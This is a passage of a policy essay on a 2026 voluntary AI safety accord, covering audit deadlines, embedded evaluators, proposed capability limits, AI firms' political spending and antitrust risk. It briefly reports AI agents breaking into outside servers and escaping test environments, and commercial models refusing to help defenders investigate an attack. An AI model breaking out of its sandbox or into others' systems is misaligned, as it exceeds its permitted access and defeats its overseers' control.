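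Amodei's signature made the shield more useful, because Trump could point out that the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down had accepted the arrangement. Amodei tried to limit that effect by telling reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Refusing to sign would have made his disagreement clearer, but it would have excluded Anthropic from the regular meetings where the other companies were to write the standards.

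### The first dates

The Accord gained a supervisor of sorts in October, when a government task force, which Clayton chairs, adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force met the six companies on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it now owns. The White House then published a schedule, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out.

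| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 | How detailed it must be |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | What counts as a minimum |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 | Its size and powers |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 | When it must finish its work |
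| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | What happens if it finds a fault |

These dates make compliance with the Accord much easier to check. In January anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a deadline it accepted in public. The companies will probably meet the December dates, because the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's study kept precise promises far better than vague ones, and hiring an auditor is one of the cheapest things the Accord requires.

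Oddly, though, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to assess. A board committee could meet on 31 January, the day the standards are due, and review compliance with rules that nobody has yet had to follow. If the dates hold, the first useful audit could not happen until 2027, and it has no deadline.

The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies set the internal standards themselves. The statement describes controls to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA. This commitment is a direct response to the summer's break-ins, and it is the most promising part of the text for applying the conduct test. If a company's model later hacked a stranger's server, the company would have trouble explaining that away, and the victim could report it even if the auditor said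 nothing.

It is harder to judge whether the companies have kept their promise to meet regularly. The December meeting between the companies and the government produced a timetable, but the companies have not yet published any shared standards. Without them, six auditors may each apply a different test, and their conclusions would be no easier to compare than the safety frameworks that followed Seoul.

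### Evaluators and pauses

Anthropic and OpenAI carried out their September promises in the autumn. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff of the non-profit METR employee-like access. It compared these staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

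OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Altman had promised "employee-like access". An agreed scope may allow less than that, though outsiders can't tell how much less without seeing the agreements.

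Both arrangements go further than the Accord requires, because the evaluators can publish. They also put one organisation, METR, inside two competing companies, so it could partly serve as the common evaluator that the Accord lacks. METR can see whether one company's safeguards are weaker than the other's, even if it can't say so in detail. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested a similar role for METR.

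The Accord probably did not cause either arrangement, since Amodei and Altman announced them on 12 September, before Zuckerberg had mentioned his idea to the Speaker. OpenAI had already acted after a serious accident, two months before the joint pledge existed. Altman spoke in July of pausing training after the Hugging Face breach, and the company reported a two-week stoppage in August, though these may be the same pause.

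Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia are therefore a better test of the Accord. Their clearest public commitment so far is the schedule of 3 December, which gives them a month to find an auditor. If they give their auditors access comparable to METR's at Anthropic, the joint pledge will have raised standards at companies that had shown less interest in raising them alone. If the auditors only read documents supplied by the company, the companies will have kept the same promise while doing much less.

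Nvidia's part will be the hardest to interpret because the company mainly makes chips, so even a strict audit of its models would affect little of its business. Huang gave up almost nothing by helping to recruit the others, whereas Amodei and Altman had already accepted outsiders in the rooms where their companies build their main products.

### Limits on capability

None of these measures restricts how capable a model may become. On 30 November, the day Amodei proposed new laws, Altman and Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on such limits among themselves. Under their plan, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would accept a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability, and the limit would rise only after they showed adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence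 than give up human control.

Brockman had now signed the Accord, proposed a stricter joint commitment and, with his wife, paid for a campaign against AI regulation. These actions are consistent if he believes that companies can restrain themselves better than legislators can restrain them. But he and Altman did not say who would enforce the limits, and without an enforcer, a company that exceeded one early would face only its competitors' disapproval. Laws, which Amodei prefers, would avoid this problem if a legislature passed them.

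The proposal also needs a way of measuring ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The test shows a model a passage one fragment at a time and records the probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next. For N fragments with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model might reach 3. Perplexity is easy to compute and tends to fall as companies train larger models on more data, so a rule could set a floor that nobody may go below until they have shown that their safeguards are good enough.

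On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. He also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them to use more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

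The last objection is the most serious for a joint commitment. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the floor could move its spending to reinforcement learning, build more dangerous models and still report a permitted score. Its competitors would see this and have to do the same or fall behind, although none of them had broken the agreement. This is again the problem of an action the agreement doesn't cover, but this one would happen inside the laboratory and wouldn't appear in any political record.

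Kaplan's objections do not rule out other kinds of limits. Companies could use several measures together, or let evaluators such as METR judge directly whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. Either approach would be harder to game than perplexity but would depend more on judgement, so the companies would have to agree on who makes it.

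## Political money, lobbying and rival alliances

Signatories can also get around a joint commitment through politics. Political spending is better documented than changes in how a laboratory trains its models, because super PACs have to report their donors and spending. Before the November 2026 elections, four of the six companies that signed the Accord, or their leaders, put large sums into politics, and they did not all back the same side.

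### The Brockmans' gift

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed its plan to spend $100 million on politicians of either party who favoured lighter AI rules. Its donors have since given $125 million, Scripps News reported. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its two founders together gave $50 million of that, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave a fifth of the total.

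The fund had announced that the couple would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. They did not make the second payment, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which cites reports in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. In June 2026 Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a Slack message that he felt "terrible" about the distraction the fund had caused them, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The Times published the message on 30 September, the day after he signed the Accord.

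He had therefore stopped giving to the fund more than three months before he signed. But the fund kept spending what he had already given. He told his staff that he had stopped, but he did not tell the public. He gave the trouble inside OpenAI as his reason and did not say that he had come to disagree with the fund's aims.

OpenAI says the gift was personal. In its statement of 1 June, it added that it had never given money to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and that it does not direct Leading the Future and cannot see into its operations. Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", according to Reuters, and said in a May 2026 interview that he disagreed with some of the fund's spending decisions.

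The separation is less clear than this suggests. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the fund. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believed he had picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the fund denied it. OpenAI said Lehane is not currently involved. Brockman has also linked his political giving to OpenAI's mission. He called the mission "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures" in a WIRED interview summarised in Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. He may have meant that he was serving a cause and not his employer, but OpenAI exists to pursue that cause.

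Critics would have a better case that OpenAI was working against its own pledge if the company had given the money itself. The source hardly matters to lawmakers, because the fund's advertisements reach the same voters either way.

The gift broke no promise in the Accord, but the case is more mixed under the shield test. Leading the Future was opposing state laws a year before the Accord existed. Its usual argument, that fifty different sets of rules would slow the industry down, doesn't depend on voluntary pledges being good enough. The closest conflict is over auditors. According to Gizmodo, a non-profit affiliated with the fund wrote around the time of OpenAI's June statement that outside audits would be important "if implemented properly and professionally", but might otherwise become politicised or fall to bureaucracies without enough expertise. Brockman later promised on OpenAI's behalf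 to hire an outside auditor. The two positions are compatible if he trusts auditors chosen by companies more than auditors chosen by governments. The promise would then be only as strong as each company's choice of auditor, which the Accord leaves open.

Some of the campaigning was also deceptive. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that marketing agencies working for Build American AI, the fund's sister non-profit, offered influencers $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Reporters also linked the non-profit to two anonymous X accounts that posed as opponents of each other. One mocked people who worry about AI, and the other, "John Doomer", pretended to be such a person and posted violent threats and images. Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind the accounts. Such accounts make people who ask for safety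 measures look dangerous, which hurts the cause the AI pledges are supposed to serve.

### Who imposed a cost

None of the other five signatories appears to have punished Brockman for the gift. It was public by February 2026, and they signed alongside him in September.

The pressure came from OpenAI's employees. In May, some of them questioned Lehane about the company's links to the fund at a tense meeting, and on 1 June the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave staff a preview of the statement. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal Slack messages. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC. That was too late to have caused Brockman's decision in June, but the May meeting could have contributed. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and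 outside the company.

Outsiders could also make supporting the fund politically damaging. Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, boasted that progressives had worked to make it "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. In mid-October Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

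In the formal models, a member that acts in ways the pledge doesn't cover goes unpunished because it hasn't broken any rule. OpenAI's employees, however, were free to object to anything their president did, even if it broke no rule. They may also have had unusual power because AI companies compete hard for researchers. A signatory whose staff agreed with its politics, or cared less about them, would not face the same pressure.

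### Money from the other signatories

The fairest way to judge Brockman's gift is to ask the same questions of the other companies that signed the Accord.

| Company | Political money | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $25 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump | Greg and Anna Brockman |
| Anthropic | $40 million to Public First Action, and $1 million to a linked super PAC | The company gave the $40 million and Dario Amodei the $1 million |
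| Meta | $65 million announced for two funds active in state elections | The company |
| xAI | More than $445 million on the 2026 elections, for all purposes | Elon Musk |
| Google | Donations to candidates of both parties | The political fund of its parent company, Alphabet |
| Nvidia | No political fund of its own | – |

Anthropic supports the other side of the regulatory dispute. Two former members of Congress founded Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said that the group could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. But NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying* noted that the group also supports two super PACs that back candidates.

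A gift restricted in this way can still increase a group's election spending. Suppose a group plans to spend $20 million on public education and $20 million on elections. If a donor gives it $20 million for education alone, the group can move its own education money to elections and double its campaign spending without breaking the donor's terms. It is not publicly known whether Public First Action did this, but Anthropic's money was a large part of its budget. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by 30 June. If Anthropic's July gift came on top of that, the company had supplied up to two fifths of the combined total.

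Education and campaigning are hard to tell apart. Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that on the day Anthropic announced its first gift, Public First Action launched advertisements praising Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on children's online safety while she was running for governor of Tennessee.

Amodei has also given his own money, as Brockman did. He gave $1 million, and several Anthropic employees together gave about $2 million more in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. If Brockman's private gift is attributed to OpenAI, Amodei's should be attributed to Anthropic, although it was only one twenty-fifth as large.

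Rivals have reason to suspect Anthropic's motives, because a law requiring expensive testing could burden smaller companies more than a leading laboratory that already does much of it. But in June Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block the release of a dangerous model and that the law should require outside auditors to test models. These rules would first affect the companies with the most capable models, including his own, and would make compulsory much of what the Accord asks companies to do voluntarily. So whatever its motive, Anthropic is spending to support binding rules rather than using a voluntary pledge to avoid them.

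Meta's political money comes from the company itself, so Meta cannot call it personal. It announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Both focus on state elections, and states are where lawmakers have passed binding AI safety rules. The combined $65 million is more than Leading the Future is known to have spent on Congress. Yet Meta's super PACs have drawn much less criticism than Brockman's gift, perhaps because nobody expected Meta to favour regulation. The announced totals don't show which candidates the super PACs helped or which laws those candidates opposed.

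The signatories' gifts to Trump may matter more than any of these. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the AI executives who met him that week had together given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects linked to him, Common Dreams reported. Trump already favoured light regulation before the lunch, so the gifts may have bought access and goodwill more than a policy change.

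### Lobbying over particular laws

Campaign money influences who writes the laws, and companies also lobby over individual bills. The first big contest, over California's SB 1047, began soon after the Seoul summit. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol and to be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic, after winning amendments, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

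All five companies had signed the Seoul commitments that May, but they disagreed about a bill on similar subjects. Their views of the bill were a poor guide to whether they kept the pledge. OpenAI opposed the bill but had a safety framework in place by the Seoul deadline, while xAI, whose owner supported the bill, published mostly placeholders.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is less demanding. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed Europe's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. This proposal comes closer to meeting the shield test than anything Brockman paid for, because a voluntary federal agreement would have replaced the state's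 requirements. OpenAI could fairly answer that meeting several overlapping sets of rules wastes effort that could go into safety, but a company can leave a voluntary agreement whenever it likes.

OpenAI then changed its position. In early 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from liability. After employees complained, it dropped that bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger one. It also suggested that SB 315, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could serve as models for federal law. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon afterwards, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act despite having spent millions against its sponsor. Transformer saw signs that the fund was following OpenAI. A simpler explanation for Build American AI's endorsement is that it came only after SB 315 had passed, when the group had nothing to lose by supporting it.

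Andreessen Horowitz did not follow. The American Innovators Network, another group it backs, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. A fund with several large donors can therefore pursue policies that one of them has given up, and a donor has little control over the fund after giving it money.

The largest dispute is over pre-emption, meaning a federal law that would override state AI laws. In 2025 Leading the Future and its sister non-profit spent $10 million campaigning for such a law. Andy Barr of Kentucky, a candidate the fund supported, has endorsed one. Public First Action's objection is narrower than its opponents suggest. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) describes the group as opposing pre-emption "without a strong federal standard", and Amodei called pre-emption of state rules "too blunt". Leading the Future also says that it wants a strong national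 framework.

Both sides therefore accept a national law in principle but disagree about how strong it must be before it replaces the state laws. The order of events matters for the joint pledges because if Congress overrode the state laws first and never agreed on a replacement, SB 53's duty to publish a framework would disappear, and only promises like those made at Seoul would remain.

Signatories also lobby against measures that aren't binding. In May 2026 an executive order was ready for Trump to sign. Under it, developers would have been expected to tell federal agencies about new frontier models and let them test the models before release. The White House postponed the order on 21 May, reportedly after Musk, Zuckerberg and the White House's own AI adviser, David Sacks, telephoned the president to object. Tech Jack Solutions' *Who Lobbied Against the AI Safety EO* relays this account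 from The Guardian and cautions that no primary source confirms it. The industry objected that an early look by a federal agency would amount to a licence, even if the order called it voluntary. Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

If the account is right, two men who signed the Accord had worked four months earlier to stop the government from checking their models. According to Lawfare, an order Trump issued in June still called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

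### The open-weights letter and the security alliance

On 24 July some signatories began working against regulation as a group. Microsoft, Nvidia and others published a letter on open-weight models that day, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American ones. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) described the letter as an effort to head off government restrictions while the White House decided how to respond.

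Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, which all later signed the Accord, endorsed the letter. This broke no pledge. The signers admitted that a developer loses control of its weights after release, and they supported testing and red-teaming, which the White House commitments of 2023 also covered. But they asked lawmakers for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas the Seoul signatories had promised to set danger thresholds in advance so that they could stop before any harm occurred. A company can consistently prepare for possible harms itself while wanting the law to wait for proven ones, but then only its voluntary promise serves to prevent harm before it occurs.

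Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Three days later, Amodei denied that he wanted to ban open-weight models or that Anthropic was protecting its closed-model business, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. In its own statement, Anthropic called for keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping "industrial-scale distillation", and testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The letter defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as an ordinary technique.

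Amodei's main argument was that an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years, so giving both sides the same model would not leave them equal. That is a serious reason to test models before release. But limits on chips and distillation would also slow Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so here too the company's interest and its argument favour the same policies.

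Also on 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops shared security tools for AI agents. Raj, in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, listed the founders and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent. Of the companies that later signed the Accord, only Nvidia and xAI, through its owner SpaceX, were founding members of the alliance.

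The alliance used the attack on Hugging Face as its main argument. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial closed models, but they refused the work because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but weaker evidence that every capable model should be open, because a laboratory could also give trusted defenders access to a closed model with fewer restrictions.

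The alliance's members take on no legal obligations, according to bluewin's *Nvidia and Tech Giants Form AI Security Alliance*, but they want common standards for secure test environments and for logs that trace what an agent did, either of which might have helped in July. By early August the alliance had more than 120 members, and a working group was drafting guidelines for sharing what companies learn from security incidents, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Companies promised the White House in 2023 to share what they learned about risks, and the alliance may do more to make that happen than the pledge did.

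The alliance is also a lobbying effort. In its founding post, Nvidia asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and argued against blanket restrictions. The alliance meets the shield test more plainly than Brockman's gift does because it presents its safety programme together with a request for lighter rules. This applies to only one kind of rule, since the post does not oppose testing or incident reporting. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen rejected the whole approach in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*. He argued that the break-in should end the "illusion" that voluntary initiatives can replace government oversight, and asked Congress for compulsory tests, audits and incident reports.

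### What the money achieved in the midterms

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections, or about $1.1 million per race, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported (85%) won, according to a count in NDTV Profit when two of the races were still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, or about $3.7 million per race, and its candidates won 10 of 17 races (59%).

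The difference in success rates is weak evidence of which group was more persuasive. Leading the Future spread its money widely and gave to many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. Any fund can achieve a high success rate by supporting people who are going to win anyway. A New York Times analysis, summarised by Common Dreams, found that the two groups had put $52.6 million into safe seats by late September. Money can still matter in those seats, because the primary usually decides who wins.

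Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, was running in such a primary for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. He lost despite the larger spending on his side, so money alone cannot explain the result. The attacks focused less on AI than on his past work for Palantir, a software company that has contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency. Leading the Future was following a method that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024, campaigning on whatever voters cared about most.

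The campaign against Bores may have been aimed mainly at other politicians. In the 2024 elections the cryptocurrency fund Fairshake supported the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tougher AI rules, told Bloomberg that both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model". Election results won't show whether lawmakers decided against sponsoring safety bills because of what happened to Bores.

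There are signs that politicians' fear of Leading the Future was limited. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with help from Public First, and so did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a candidate who lost the Senate race in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state. It also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the fund's donors oppose. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, which gives politicians a reason to ignore the fund.

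The spending also provoked more spending. Brad Carson, who helped launch Public First, called Leading the Future "the forcing function" for his own group, and Public First Action attributed a June surge in donations to a backlash against its opponents' campaign. This is a kind of contagion, but in campaign budgets instead of safeguards. Neither side could stop without leaving the elections to the other, so two signatories of the same safety pledge supported opposite sides of a contest that cost at least $117 million.

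Leading the Future has a lasting advantage because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The companies that wanted a climate law in 2010 could not get 60 votes either. A fund that wants weak rules or none can succeed by winning over a minority of senators, while Public First needs a broad majority and a president who will sign.

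### What spending records leave out

Much political activity doesn't appear in public records. Non-profits such as Build American AI and Public First Action don't have to name their donors, and the public knows about Anthropic's $40 million because Anthropic announced it. Federal lobbying reports list a company's total quarterly spending and the bills it discussed, but not necessarily which side it took. A phone call from a chief executive to the president, like those that reportedly delayed the executive order, may not appear in them. It is therefore hardest to hold signatories accountable for the least visible lobbying, which may also be the most effective.

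Even a complete record would not show why someone gave. Brockman may sincerely think badly written laws would make AI less safe, he may want to protect a company whose success has made him rich, or he may not separate the two motives. The same doubts apply to Amodei's gift.

The records also don't show how carefully a company tests its models. In February 2026 Anthropic announced its first $20 million for stronger regulation and withdrew its promise to pause training when its safeguards fell short. These decisions are consistent if the company thinks only a law can make everyone stop. But anyone who took the donation as a sign of stricter safety work would have been wrong. OpenAI, by contrast, halted part of its training for two weeks and strengthened its test environments during a summer when the fund its president had supported was campaigning against regulation.

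Evidence from inside the companies would be more useful. METR staff now have access to both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders paid for opposing campaigns. If METR reported that safeguards had weakened at only one company, critics could ask whether politics had anything to do with it, but they could not be sure because the companies differ in many other ways.

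## Whether the law enforces such pledges or forbids them

If evaluators found that a signatory had weakened its safeguards, nobody could penalise it under the pledges themselves. American regulators and courts can enforce a joint pledge in some cases and forbid it in others. A regulator can punish a company that breaks a public promise, on the ground that the promise misled its customers. But a court can also punish competitors for making a promise together, because antitrust law forbids rivals to agree on how much they will produce.

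### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX). They filed in a federal court in Northern California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They are suing under the Sherman Act, the 1890 law that prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade".

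The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement and that it harmed competition. As evidence of an agreement, they point out that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on 12 September. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they say the coordination began in July, when people at the leading laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" in a statement. On harm, they argue that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their models more slowly than competition would force them to.

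The first part looks harder to prove. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself show an agreement. But rivals can conspire without meeting in private. In a 1939 case about film distributors, the Court inferred an agreement because each company had accepted an invitation that it knew the others had also received. Still, the September endorsements were vague about how much anyone would slow down, which helps the defendants.

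Losing a private antitrust suit could be expensive, because courts triple the damages. If ten million subscribers each paid $240 a year and an agreed slowdown made the service worth 5% less to them, they would lose $120 million a year. Tripling one year's loss would make the award $360 million, and the subscribers could collect all of it from any one defendant.

The plaintiffs accept that AI development may need to slow down for safety, but they object to companies doing it jointly, which they call a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't mind if the companies ask the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. A company can also slow down alone. OpenAI stopped some training in the summer, and Fortune reported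 in late September that it was pausing a second time after its agents had again escaped a test environment. But both pauses followed accidents. A company that has had no accident faces the prisoner's dilemma, and the plaintiffs' position leaves it to solve that by itself or persuade the government to step in.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to move the dispute out of court into arbitration. The subscribers opposed both moves, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that by 16 November the judge had refused to let the company split off. That ruling did not decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

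On 12 November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, brought the opposite complaint in a California state court. They want a judge to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, arguing that doing so without adequate safeguards breaks the state's unfair competition law, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Four of the five companies are also defending themselves against the group that accuses them of slowing down.

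### Why a safety motive may not be a defence

Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, and that the choice between the two methods would then probably decide the case.

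Even the rule of reason may not let courts weigh safety benefits against lost competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the only question was how the ban affected competition. One antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the case in doubting that agencies or courts could accept safer AI as compensation for lost competition. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but noted that industries have long passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures.

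Whether a pledge is legal depends largely on what the companies agree to do. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow capability development with a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend. Amodei's plan includes the riskier kind, since he suggested that companies might agree on checkpoints that a capable model must pass, or on limits to the computing power used in training. The capability ceiling that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November would raise the same difficulty.

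The Accord's regular meetings do not change this. The president's presence at the signing gives the companies no antitrust immunity, because only Congress can grant it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that the companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the scheme.

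But the meetings are probably lawful as the text describes them. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical information, such as model vulnerabilities and incident reports, from discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cybersecurity was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The Accord commits its members to discussing standards rather than speed, so the companies' lawyers should have little reason to object.

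### The argument over a waiver

Amodei had expected this problem. In his essay, he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which officials would not have to attend. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had by October asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

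Few people in Washington liked the idea. Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opposed a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would keep smaller competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

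Others think the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern, and the department was considering new guidance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance.

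The available forms of protection differ in a way that matters after September's lawsuit.

| Protection | Who provides it | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Congress | Can rule them out |
| Policy statement | FTC and Justice Department | None directly, though a judge may find it persuasive |
| Letter reviewing one specific plan | Justice Department | None directly |
| Registration of joint research | The companies notify both agencies under a federal law | Limits damages to the actual loss |

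Kanter's and Woodward's reassurances indicate what the government is likely to do, but they can't prevent a subscriber from suing. A lawyer advising a cautious board would consider that risk.

Some legislators want the companies to go further than the Accord anyway. On 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, urged all the frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. They sponsored the AI safety laws of New York, Illinois and California, but their request is not a defence under federal antitrust law.

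### Why members may hesitate to police each other

Antitrust risk interferes most with monitoring and punishment, which sustain pledges in the formal models. To monitor a pacing agreement, AI companies would have to tell each other about their training runs, capabilities and planned releases, the very information antitrust lawyers tell competitors not to share.

Punishing a member also carries legal risk. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dressmakers had refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and had fined members who broke the boycott. The Supreme Court held the scheme unlawful even if the copying was itself wrong. An industry body can also be sued over its safety testing. In 1961 the Court allowed a heater manufacturer to sue the American Gas Association for refusing its product a seal of approval that gas suppliers relied on. Signatories that expelled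 a careless developer, or agreed to deny it chips or cloud services, could expect a similar suit. Since those who did the punishing would bear the legal risk while every signatory benefited from a stronger pledge, each would prefer to leave it to others.

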